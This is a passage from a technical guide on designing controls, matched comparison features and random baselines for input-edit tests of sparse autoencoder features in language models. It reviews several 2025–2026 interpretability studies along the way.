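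Inserting neutral text of equal length as the control rules out the extra tokens, the shifted positions and the interruption as explanations for the difference. The neutral text should be ordinary prose, since random words would differ from the hedge in fluency. Both the hedge and the neutral text should also vary across reviews. If every review receives the same hedge and the same sentence about a brown box, five hundred reviews still test only one pair of sentences, and a single word, such as "manual", could produce the whole difference.

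### The same words without the concept, and the concept in other words

A neutral control doesn't share the hedge's words, so those words, rather than the uncertainty, could be what raises the feature. To rule that out, the researcher needs a control that uses the hedge's words without expressing uncertainty, and a second targeted edit that expresses uncertainty without those words. With the hedge and the neutral sentence, these form a two-by-two design that varies wording and uncertainty separately.

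| | The reviewer is uncertain | The reviewer is not uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "I", "not" and "sure" | "I am not sure, but it might last a year." | "I am sure it will last a year, not a month." |
| Contains none of them | "How long it will last is anyone's guess." | "It came in a brown box with a printed manual." |

A feature that tracks uncertainty should be more active in the left column than in the right. A feature that responds to the individual words should be more active in the top row than in the bottom. A feature active only in the top left corner may respond to the phrase "not sure", which no other sentence contains.

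Unlike in the controls, the feature should rise in the sentence at the bottom left, so the researcher shouldn't subtract that sentence's activation change. The change is a separate test of whether the label holds when the wording changes.

A control for the exact phrase is harder to write. In "The leaflet said: Not sure? Call us", the phrase appears and the reviewer expresses no doubt, but the leaflet addresses a customer who has doubts, so a feature that tracks uncertainty in general could reasonably respond to it. If the feature rises, the researcher can't tell whether it responds to the phrase or the control was too close in meaning to the edit. It would be safer to decide beforehand whether "uncertainty" means the writer's own uncertainty or any mention of it.

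### Ma and colleagues' test of "reasoning" features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) applies both ideas on a large scale. Many researchers look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text, but the solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider". A feature that responds only to these phrases would separate the two sets just as well.

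The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect such features. It models the activity on a reasoning text as $h = a v_1 + b g$. Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the token "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways to word the same reasoning. A sparse code with penalty $\lambda$ gives the cue a coefficient of $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$, so a strong cue survives almost intact. For the varied part, the expected sum of squared coefficients is at most

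$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Without the penalty it would be $b^2$. If $\lambda = b/2$, the code keeps at most 48% of $b^2$ when the variation covers 16 directions, and at most 0.3% when it covers 144. Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for the experiments, because they take the decoder directions as given and don't model how an SAE learns them.

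#### Inserting associated tokens

They ran 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a method of ranking features. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, or General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large public corpus. They cut every text to 64 tokens and summarised each feature by its maximum activation. In each configuration they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, though one configuration yielded only 78.

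For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the passage, replacing random words, or adding a common three-token sequence. They measured the rise with Cohen's $d$, the difference in mean activation divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the largest of the eight results. They counted a feature as responding if $d$ was at least 0.2 and the difference was statistically significant, and called the effect large if $d$ was at least 0.8.

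| Model | Responding, s1K | Responding, General Inquiry | Large effect, s1K | Large effect, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (three layers) | 45–79% | 56–83% | 23–54% | 29–47% |
| Gemma-3-4B (three layers) | 89–90% | 72–79% | 58–66% | 39–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 67% | 37% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 43% | 8% | 6% |
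| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 43% | 2% | 1% |

The paper emphasises a range of 45% to 90%, which covers the 14 main configurations (the first three rows). Two further configurations, which ranked the features of Gemma-3-4B by other measures, gave 95% and 96%, and the full range is 43% to 96%. The size of the effect varies more than the share of features that respond. In the Gemma-2 models, about half of the features responded, but few responded strongly.

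#### Searching for counterexamples

In the main configurations, 364 features did not respond to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them, with at most 20 from any configuration. They showed a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the tokens and texts on which a feature was most active and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text, which correspond to the top right and bottom left of the square:

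- ordinary text with the suspected pattern, which counted as a false positive if the feature reached half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples;
- paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning texts, which counted as false negatives if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For each feature, Gemini wrote five examples of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three valid examples of each. It then classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine.

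The examples are often persuasive. One feature was as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on the opening of a worked arithmetic problem. It did not activate on a paraphrase that added 7 marbles and 2 marbles without the words "I need to".

#### How much the missing controls matter

All eight ways of inserting tokens used tokens associated with the feature, and neither the paper nor its appendices report inserting neutral ones. The paper therefore compares edited text only with unedited text, which is the weakest control. Three arbitrary tokens seem unlikely to produce the large effects, but they might produce the small ones, with $d$ between 0.2 and 0.5, which 14 to 25 features showed in each main configuration.

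Position is a particular concern because tokens inserted at the start can change the activations on all the original words. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on s1K, putting the tokens at the start gave the largest effect for 69.7% of features. Inserting three neutral tokens in the same place would have shown how much of the rise came from the insertion itself.

Ma and colleagues also treated the passages with and without the tokens as independent samples, although they describe them as the same texts. The effect of this on the significance test probably changed few classifications. With 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the thresholds on $d$ determined most classifications. But $d$ divides the average change by how much the passages differ from one another, so a feature that rose slightly in every passage could fall below 0.2 and count as unresponsive.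 A paired analysis would detect it. For this reason, the published shares may be too low.

Keeping the strongest of eight results inflates the measured effect of the insertions. If the insertions had no effect, the best of eight would reach 0.2 by chance for fewer than one feature in a hundred, so chance can't explain the main result. The more serious possibility is that inserting any tokens has a small real effect, which would also have eight chances to pass the threshold. A fair control would insert neutral tokens in the same eight ways and also keep the largest result.

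For the typical feature, inserting the tokens accounts for only part of the difference in activation between the original text and reasoning text. In the same configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised the median activation from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 on reasoning text. They raised the mean from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text, but a few very active features presumably dominate the mean.

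The search for counterexamples shows that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often the feature is active on ordinary text without reasoning, or how often it misses reasoning in practice. Gemini could try up to 50 texts of each kind, adjusting them after every round, and it needed three successes. Still, counterexamples seem to have been easy to find. Of the 153 features in the paper's statistics on the search, 115 finished within two rounds and three reached the limit of ten.

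Some of the counterexamples are also questionable controls. One text that Gemini wrote as non-reasoning describes working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Many readers would call that reasoning, so a genuine reasoning feature should activate on it. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. One replaced a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a single statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. This keeps the topic but drops the steps, so a genuine reasoning feature could correctly stay inactive on it.

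Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the verdict, so an independent check of whether each text contains reasoning would help. Running the whole procedure on features with well-established meanings, such as those for a particular language, would also help. If the search rejected most of these too, the result for reasoning features would mean much less.

The insertions are still strong evidence against relying on a comparison of two sets of texts to select features, because many of the features selected this way respond to a few words. The evidence that no single feature tracks reasoning is weaker, and Ma and colleagues don't claim this in general. They leave open that some features respond to both cues and reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many features.

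### An edit optimised equally hard for another feature

When the targeted edit comes from a token search like those in ContextBench, the control edit should come from an equal amount of search, because heavily optimised text may be unusual in ways that raise many features at once. The researcher can run the same search for a different feature, with the same starting prompts, number of rounds, candidates per round and fluency limits.

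The researcher then measures the chosen feature on both texts. If it rises about as much on the text written for the other feature, the rise is a general effect of heavily optimised text. Some features are easier to raise than others, so equal search effort can raise them by different amounts, and a search that barely raised its target feature makes a weak control. The researcher should therefore report how much each search raised its target feature.

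This control can't detect a wrong label. If a feature labeled "uncertainty" really responds to the word "maybe", only the search targeting that feature will fill its text with "maybe", and the excess change will be large even though the label is wrong.

A version of the same control would take little extra work in Ma and colleagues' experiment, because each configuration already has a list of top tokens for every feature. A researcher could insert each feature's tokens and measure all 100 features, giving a 100-by-100 table of effects. In each measured feature's row, the diagonal entry is the effect of its own tokens, and the other entries are the effects of other features' tokens. Features chosen by the same method often share tokens such as "First" and "need", so the comparison should use only pairs of features whose lists don't overlap.

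### Changing the subject or another noun

The best controls sometimes make the same kind of change to a different part of the sentence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a control for subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". The targeted edit changes the subject, while the control changes only another noun, which should not affect the correct verb.

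If a sentence opens with "The key to the cabinet", the next verb should be "is". Changing "key" to "keys" makes the correct verb "are", while changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" leaves it as "is". Both edits make one noun plural, so they hardly differ in length, topic, fluency or number of changed words. A feature that responds to any plural noun would rise under both edits, but one for a plural subject should rise only when the subject changes.

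This control is close to the targeted edit but lacks the concept, because grammar determines exactly which noun counts. Few concepts have such an exact rule. For the hedge, the closest equivalent is a sentence that attributes the same doubt to someone else, such as "My brother is not sure, but it might last a year." This works only if the label refers to the writer's own uncertainty.

However, the paper uses these prompts to edit activations, not to test whether input edits raise features. It counts an attempt as a success when only the subject edit switches the verb. When the researchers chose features by the usual importance ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the features that mainly reconstruct the dominant direction raised the rate to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64–65% with either selection method.

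Those rates combine two requirements, so a failure can mean that the features didn't switch the verb after the subject edit, or that they also switched it after the control edit. Anyone adapting the prompts to an input test should report the activation change after each edit separately. They should also choose the features on one set of nouns and sentence patterns and test them on another, so that a feature for the word "keys" isn't mistaken for a feature for plural subjects.

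### Replacing the question or the image

When a model takes an image and a question, a control can edit either one. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied three such models, including Google's PaliGemma 2. To find features for spatial relations, they looked for ones that were active on more tokens when the questions contained words such as "left" or "above". Because such features might respond to the words rather than the images, they then kept the images, replaced the questions with neutral prompts, and discarded every feature that was no longer active. About 60% of the candidates remained.

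One of the neutral prompts, "Describe how the items are arranged," contains none of the words used to pick the spatial questions, but it still asks about spatial arrangement. A feature that responds to any question about layout would therefore pass the test, whatever the image contained. "What colours are in the picture?" would better test whether a feature is responding to the question rather than the image. However, a model may represent spatial relations less when the prompt doesn't ask about them, so a real spatial feature could also stop activating.

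Batra and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the image, which lowered the features' mean activation in every domain they tested: spatial relations, safety and reading text in images. So the features depend on something in the image. What that something is depends on the replacement:

- A blank image removes the objects, but also all colour, texture and detail, so any feature that needs a picture will fall.
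- Visual noise keeps detail and contrast, but it looks like nothing in an ordinary photograph.
- Shuffled pieces of the original keep its colours and textures, and break up both the objects and their arrangement.
- A different photograph is a natural image, but it changes the objects as well as their positions.
- A mirror image keeps the objects and reverses left and right, which makes it the closest control for a feature labelled "left of".

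The measured effect can vary greatly with the control edit. For example, a feature might have an activation of 10 on the original image, 1 on a blank image, 3 on noise, 7 on another photograph and 9 on the mirror image. The measured effect would then be 9, 7, 3 or 1, depending on the control. All four differences are correct, but only the comparison with the mirror image tests whether the feature distinguishes left from right. Reporting only the comparison with the blank image would make the feature look highly specific.

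### Comparing with the strongest control

A researcher who uses several controls needs a rule for combining them. Averaging them is risky because a few weak controls can hide a strong one. A stricter rule is to compare against the strongest control, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) does in one of its scores. The benchmark measures how well AI agents find features for 20 concepts in Gemma-2-9B-IT. To test steering, the researchers steer with the chosen feature, steer with a random direction of equal size, or leave the network alone. A language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each output expresses the concept. The score is the mean rating with the feature minus the higher of the other two means, as a percentage of the largest possible gain of 4 points, with a minimum of zero. Reference features chosen by experts scored 57.75, and the best agent's features scored 31.47.

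This score concerns the network's output under steering, but the rule carries over to input edits. For feature $j$, $N$ reviews and controls $c = 1, \dots, C$, the quantity to report is the smallest mean excess change,

$$\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_j(x_i^{T}) - a_j(x_i^{c})\right].$$

If the targeted edit's mean effect minus the largest control mean is positive, the targeted edit beat every control on average. Each control's effect is averaged over all reviews before the largest is chosen. Suppose one control raises the feature by 2 in half of the reviews, another raises it by 2 in the other half, and neither has any effect elsewhere. Each has a mean effect of 1. Picking the stronger control separately for every review would give 2, and would put the targeted edit at a greater disadvantage with each noisy control added.

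Tan and colleagues don't apply this rule to activations on input text. Instead, they write texts that express the concept, neutral texts, and "hard negatives", which are easy to confuse with the concept. For a feature that should respond to text written in Portuguese, an English text about Portuguese is a hard negative. Their activation score pools the hard negatives and neutral texts as controls. It takes the probability that the feature is more active on a random text with the concept than on a random control text, and rescales it so that 50% gives zero.

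Pooling the two kinds of control text makes a passing score easier to reach. For example, if half of the control texts are hard negatives, and the feature separates target texts perfectly from the neutral texts but no better than chance from the hard negatives, the pooled probability is 75% and the score is 50 out of 100. Scoring the two groups separately and keeping the lower result would give zero, which better describes a feature that responds to any mention of Portuguese.

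Because the rule is strict, a single control that contains the concept can hide a real effect, just as the text about the bookshelf counts against a genuine reasoning feature. The researcher should therefore have each control checked for the concept before encoding any text with the SAE, and should publish the result for every control alongside the smallest result. Readers who think one control is too close to the concept can then see the results for the others.

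## Choosing the features and the comparison features

A hedge that raises the "uncertainty" features more than every control edit does may raise hundreds of other features just as much. Control edits alone can't reveal this, so the researcher also has to measure other features under the same edits. The choice of these comparison features matters a great deal because an SAE has tens of thousands of features, most of them inactive on any given review, and it is easy to pick ones that are certain to rise less than the chosen features.

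### Fixing the chosen features

The researcher should record the indices of the chosen features before encoding any edited test review. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to choose features that happened to rise, and so count chance rises as evidence.

The researcher can choose features by label, for example by taking every feature whose published label mentions uncertainty, doubt or hedging. This needs no data from the researcher, but some labels will be wrong, and the search will often return several features with nearly the same label. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, and about 15% of the feature names were near-duplicates. The researcher can keep all the matching features and average them, but can't pick one after seeing which rises most.

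The other way is to rank features on separate texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sorted a model's answers into three pools. Pool A held answers to introspective questions that used words such as "consciousness", pool B held answers to the same questions without those words, and pool C held answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for soup. With $\bar a_A$, $\bar a_B$ and $\bar a_C$ for the features' mean activations in each pool, the score of feature $j$ is

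$$s_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\bar a_A - \bar a_B)_j + z(\bar a_A - \bar a_C)_j\right],$$

where $z$ subtracts the average over all features and divides by the standard deviation over all features. For the product reviews, A could hold uncertain reviews, B confident reviews of the same products, and C unrelated text. Because the score is an average, a feature that separates reviews from unrelated text very well can rank high even if it barely separates uncertain reviews from confident ones. Using the lower of the two contrasts would prevent this.

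Other ranking rules are in use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four, which rank features by the difference in mean activation, the difference in how often the feature is active, both differences together, or the mutual information between activation and behaviour. The rules can produce different lists, so the researcher also has to fix the rule and the number of features in advance.

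Shen's work suggests how strictly to separate the data. In one test, Shen used three disjoint sets of trial protocols: one to propose two names for each feature, one to choose between the names, and one to score the chosen name. The test included 162 SAE features that had passed an earlier check, which used the same passages to choose each name and score it. With separate text and new names, 46% of these features passed. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as the number of passages, so reusing the text may not explain the whole drop.

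An edit test also needs three separate sets of reviews for ranking the features, measuring how often and how strongly each feature is normally active, and running the test. The test should also use new hedging sentences. If the ranking texts and the test edits both contain "I am not sure", a feature that responds to that specific phrase can rank highly and will then pass the test.

### Checking that the ranking is stable

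When a ranking is based on a few hundred texts, a few unusual texts may determine which features come top. A simple way to check this is to bootstrap the ranking. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from each pool, with replacement, so that some texts appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the ranking, repeat this several hundred times, and count how often each feature is among the top features.

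Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this 500 times for Qwen3-1.7B. Their 12 main features were in the top 50 every time, but the ranks within the top 50 varied a lot.

| Feature's label | 95% interval for its rank | Share of resamples in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind | 1 to 2 | 100% |
| Wonder and the cosmos | 3 to 22 | 100% |
| AI self-disclaimer | 8 to 17 | 100% |

An inclusion rate therefore means little unless the cut-off is also given. A test of the top five features would almost never have included the disclaimer feature, and would have included the wonder feature in only some resamples. The rate to report is the one for the cut-off that the test uses.

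The researcher also has to choose the right unit to resample in the bootstrap. Qwen's 4,000 answers came from only 40 prompts, with 100 answers to each. Resampling answers shows how the ranking would vary with new answers to the same prompts, but new prompts could change it more. If several of the reviews come from the same customer or concern the same product, the researcher should resample customers or products rather than individual reviews.

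Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked whether the pools differed by more than chance. They shuffled the answers among the pools 200 times, each time recording the largest difference in mean activation between pools A and C for any feature. This difference averaged 1.43, and no shuffle came close to the 31.55 found in the real pools. But the feature with the 31.55 difference ranked only 15th by the combined score. The test therefore shows that the pools differ, but not whether the ranking put the right features on top.

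Neither check can detect a bad label. For example, if uncertain reviewers say "I" more often than confident ones, a feature for "I" will rank high in every resample.

### Random features and matched features

Drawing comparison features at random from the whole SAE is simplest, but it gives a very weak comparison. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000. The chance that it is active anywhere in a 20-token hedge is about 0.2%, so its excess change will be zero in nearly every review. If the comparison set $M$ contains fifty such features, the second term of the feature contrast $F$ is close to zero, and $F$ is almost the same as the average excess change of the chosen features.

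Features differ greatly in how much they activate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. Across the SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs more than 30%. A random draw of 50 from 64,000 features has less than a 1% chance of including any of the top ten, whose activations are the most likely to change when a text changes.

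The comparison features should therefore be drawn from features that are active on this kind of text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a similar rule, fixed before the run, to choose unrelated features for a steering experiment. A feature was eligible if its mean activation on the practical answers was at least 1.0 and its score $s_j$ was between −0.5 and 0.5. Only 71 of roughly 32,000 features qualified.

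Ideally, each comparison feature should be active about as often as its chosen feature, and about as strongly when it is active. Matching both frequency and strength brings the features' standard deviations closer together, so the scaled and unscaled versions of $F$ will differ less.

#### Caliper matching

A caliper is the largest difference the researcher will accept between two matched features. The procedure has four steps:

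1. On held-out, unedited reviews, measure the share of reviews on which each feature is active, and its average activation on those reviews.
2. Take the logarithm of both numbers, because they vary over several orders of magnitude.
3. For each chosen feature, list the other features that lie within the caliper on both measures, leaving out any that the edit is also meant to raise.
4. Draw comparison features from that list. If it is empty, drop the chosen feature from the matched analysis and report this.

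With a caliper of 0.1 on the base-10 logarithm, a feature active on 8% of reviews can be matched only with features active on about 6.4% to 10.1%. The measurements have to come from unedited reviews, because matching features on their activity after the hedge would remove the difference that the test is meant to find.

A narrow caliper gives closer matches but leaves more features unmatched. The usual measure of imbalance is the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation. For example, matching might lower the imbalance in how often the features are active from 0.7 (large) to 0.05 (negligible) but leave 40% of the chosen features unmatched.

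Such a loss may be acceptable in a survey of thousands of features, but an edit test may have only five chosen features, and losing two changes the claim. The features without a match will usually be those with extreme frequencies, so the remaining features aren't a fair sample of the original five. The researcher can widen the caliper for the unmatched features, and should report the contrast with and without them.

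### Near neighbours

The hardest comparison is with features that closely resemble the chosen one. Researchers usually find these by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. SAEs often divide one broad concept among several features (feature splitting). For example, an SAE may have one feature for doubts about the future and another for hedged opinions, and the text "I am not sure, but it might last a year" should raise both.

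Liu and colleagues found signs of such splitting in steering. They trained linear classifiers on the network's activity and compared each SAE feature with the classifier's direction. Similarity fell quickly with rank, but a few low-ranked features were still closely aligned with that direction. Replacing some of the top-ranked features with near neighbours, at reduced strength, often improved steering. On a detoxification task, the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3% with Llama-2-7B, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% with Gemma-2-2B under the same ranking rule. So a feature's neighbour sometimes has the same effect.

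How to treat neighbours depends on the claim. If the claim is that the SAE has features for uncertainty in general, a rise in a neighbour supports it, and using that neighbour as a comparison feature would wrongly push $F$ towards zero. If the claim is that one particular feature tracks doubts about the future, its neighbours are the most informative comparison, and the hedge should raise them less than it raises that feature. I would leave neighbours above a preset similarity out of $M$ and report their changes separately, since readers may disagree about how narrow the label is meant to be.

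### Many draws instead of one

Even after matching, a result based on a single set of comparison features can depend heavily on which features were drawn. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew five sets of three from their 71 eligible features, each with a combined direction of nearly the same length as that of the three chosen features. They suppressed each set and counted how often the output was broken by a simple standard, such as one word repeated many times in a row. The rates for the five sets were 8.3%, 8.3%, 15.3%, 27.8% and 54.2%. Suppressing the chosen features broke 4.2% of outputs, but it also produced the placeholder text mentioned earlier, which appeared in none of the 360 completions from the comparison sets.

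Liu and colleagues used 32 random draws. For each, they kept the 50 top-ranked features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the top 100 features did. The result depended on the draw, so with only one they might have concluded that the ranking beat random selection, or the reverse. The experiment does not show how unrelated features respond to an input edit, because the draws came from features that already ranked high and the outcome was steering success.

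For an edit test, the researcher can draw a thousand sets from the matched lists, each as large as the chosen set, and compute the average excess change for each. The useful result is the share of sets whose average is at least as high as the chosen set's. A thousand sets drawn from 71 features overlap heavily, and drawing more sets doesn't add features to the pool, so the researcher should also report the pool's size.

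### Scoring every edit on every feature

A random comparison set will contain few features that could plausibly respond to an edit as strongly as the chosen ones. The cross-target table provides a harder test by comparing features that each have a targeted edit of their own. The researcher writes an edit and a matched control for each of several concepts, then measures every feature under every edit. This takes little work beyond the edits themselves, because encoding a text gives the activations of all features at once.

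In this made-up example, each entry is the mean excess change in standard deviations, and each edit has its own matched control.

| Feature's label | Hedge | Insult | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | **1.4** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hostility | 0.5 | **2.0** | 0.2 |
| Gratitude | 0.4 | 1.1 | **0.6** |

If the labels are right, each diagonal entry should be the largest in its row and column. Each column shows how one edit changes the different features, as in the feature contrast, and each row shows how the different edits change one feature. Thanking the seller raises the "gratitude" feature more than the other two features, but an insult raises it almost twice as much as the thanks does, so its diagonal entry is the largest in its column but not in its row. Perhaps the feature responds to any remark addressed to the seller. A researcher who had tested only the thanks would have reported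 a feature-specific rise.

There is also an innocent explanation for a large entry off the diagonal. Some edits are simply stronger than others, and some features are more easily raised. Let $T_{jk}$ be the excess change of feature $j$ under the edit written for feature $k$. If nothing is specific, each entry might be just the sum of a term for the feature and a term for the edit, $T_{jk} = r_j + c_k$. Both terms cancel in

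$$T_{jj} + T_{kk} - T_{jk} - T_{kj},$$

which is then zero, and a positive value means that the two features respond differently to the two edits. For "hostility" and "gratitude" it is 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.1 = 1.3. So the "gratitude" feature does respond relatively more to thanks than the "hostility" feature does, even though an insult raises it most. The single number would hide that problem, which is a good reason to publish the whole table.

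The choice of concepts matters as much as the choice of controls. Hedges, insults and thanks are easy to tell apart. Adding edits for pessimism, negation and questions would make a diagonal result for "uncertainty" much harder to get and much more informative.

#### The mismatched-name check in *SAE-Audit*

Shen ran a check that resembles such a table. A language model wrote five passages to fit each feature's name. Shen scored each feature on passages written for another feature's name, counting a passage as a hit if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on example passages. The hit rate was 2% to 4% for SAE features and 36% to 66% for single neurons of the network and random directions.

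The mismatched passages showed that the neurons and random directions were active on almost any text. If Shen had scored them only on passages written for their own names, they would have looked successful. A low rate on mismatched passages is encouraging for an SAE feature, but a feature that is almost never active would also have a low rate. So the rate should be reported with the result for the feature's own passages.

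For that purpose, Shen reports the probability that a feature is more active on a passage written for its own name than on one written for another name, where 0.5 is chance. For predicting whether a trial would be completed, this probability was 0.76 for SAE features, 0.71 for random directions and 0.68 for neurons. This gap is far smaller than the one in the mismatched check. An SAE feature active on half of its own passages and none of the others would score 0.75, so these features may often have stayed inactive on text their names describe.

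The comparison also somewhat favoured the SAE, because its features had already passed the earlier naming check, which excluded features active on more than a quarter of the passages. The neurons and random directions had not been filtered this way. Shen's passages had no base inputs, so the check measures how well names fit whole texts. A study of edits would also have to measure how activations change from the base input to the edited one.

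### SAEs with random parts

All the comparisons so far use features from the same SAE, so they can't test whether training the SAE mattered. A researcher choosing from tens of thousands of random directions might also find some that respond to hedges, and those might respond more strongly than their matched neighbours.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs to test this kind of possibility. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and alongside them three versions with random parts:

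- The frozen-decoder version keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder directions, and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

On several standard measures, the versions with random parts came close to the ordinary SAEs, though the closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen version. When a language model used a feature's description to predict which texts activated the feature, its accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. On a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, the ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 and the soft-frozen one about 0.73. The frozen-decoder version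 scored 0.57 to 0.62 on that test, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.63. These two versions explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the network's activity, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen one.

The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of up to 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, among 73,728 directions drawn uniformly at random in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions (the number of features in these SAEs), the one closest to a given target will have a cosine of only about 0.09 to it. Training can therefore pull a soft-frozen feature much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would, so the soft-frozen version's good scores are weak evidence that random features do as well as learned ones.

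The right baseline for an input-edit test is an SAE with a frozen random encoder, because the test reads activations and the encoder produces them. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder, so its features may have learned to respond to uncertainty. Korznikov and colleagues ran a fairly similar test, though without input edits. They chose the single feature that best separated texts with a concept, such as a topic or a sentiment, from texts without it, and used it to classify texts. With about 225 active features per token, accuracy was 0.70 for the ordinary SAE, 0.70 for the frozen decoder and 0.65 for the frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder directions therefore gave most of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing.

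Shen found a larger gap. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the descriptions of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen picked the best feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. SAE features reached an F1 above 0.5 for 58 attributes, random directions for 19 and neurons for 5. Some successes may be trivial, because a feature that is active on every trial passes 0.5 whenever more than a third of the trials have the attribute. Still, SAE features were clearly better here, although random directions had some use.

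To apply this baseline to the reviews, the researcher would train several frozen-encoder SAEs on the same layer. They would then choose features from each SAE with the same ranking rule and ranking texts, match comparison features in the same way, and run the same edits. This baseline works best when the researcher chose the original features by ranking, because features chosen by published label have no counterpart in a random SAE.

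If the ordinary SAE gives a clearly larger feature contrast than random directions do, its training produced features that better separate the hedge from the control. The label could still be wrong, since a trained feature for the words "not sure" would also give a larger contrast. If the contrasts are similar, the result can't support the claim that the SAE discovered a feature for uncertainty. The chosen feature may still rise specifically under the hedge, but that would be because the network's activity differs between hedged and neutral text in enough ways for a random direction to detect, and because the search covered a large set of features.

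### Networks with random weights

A more drastic baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every interpretability method on such a network and counting a finding only if it exceeds what the random network gives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because they hadn't corrected for the thousands of comparisons they had made.

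The paper's small demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, a language model from 2018. Some components of the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level and without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple classifier trained on the activity also did better than chance. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove the correlations, and the harder cases are effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than in a random network. For classifiers of this kind, the paper reports that comparison with a random network eliminated some false findings and substantially reduced the size of others.

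A random network can produce such results because it still receives the words. Each token has its own vector, even if the vector is random, and later layers mix these vectors without erasing all the differences. An SAE trained on the network's activations could well have a feature for "sure", and the hedge would raise that feature more than the sentence about the box would.

So the random network mainly tests how much of the contrast depends on what the network has learned. If the random network's features, chosen and tested in the same way, show a contrast as large as the trained network's, the different words in the two edits can explain the result, and the test gives no evidence that the trained network represents uncertainty. If the trained network's contrast is clearly larger, something it learned contributes. That might be uncertainty, but it might also be grammar or the familiar phrase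 "not sure", so this baseline can't replace the controls that vary the wording.

According to the paper, a modest number of random networks is enough for a formal comparison. With $B$ networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is just under 0.05 for $B = 20$. But each network needs its own SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train one SAE on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training 20 SAEs would take about ten days, plus the time to choose features for each.

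A cheaper null in the same paper applies a random rotation to the activity at the layer under study. For an SAE, the researcher would rotate every vector in the same way before encoding it with the existing SAE. If $Q$ is the rotation, the value of feature $j$ before the cut-off depends on

$$w_j \cdot (Qx) = (Q^{\top} w_j) \cdot x,$$

so rotating the activity is equivalent to turning all the encoder directions together. The lengths of the vectors and the angles between features stay the same, but the directions no longer have anything to do with what the SAE learned. It is a quick substitute for a frozen-encoder SAE, and the result has the same meaning. The learned thresholds will no longer suit the rotated activity, so the number of active features may change sharply, except in a TopK SAE, where $k$ limits it. The researcher should check that number, and repeat the ranking and matching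 for every rotation, before comparing the contrasts.

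## Comparing the changes statistically

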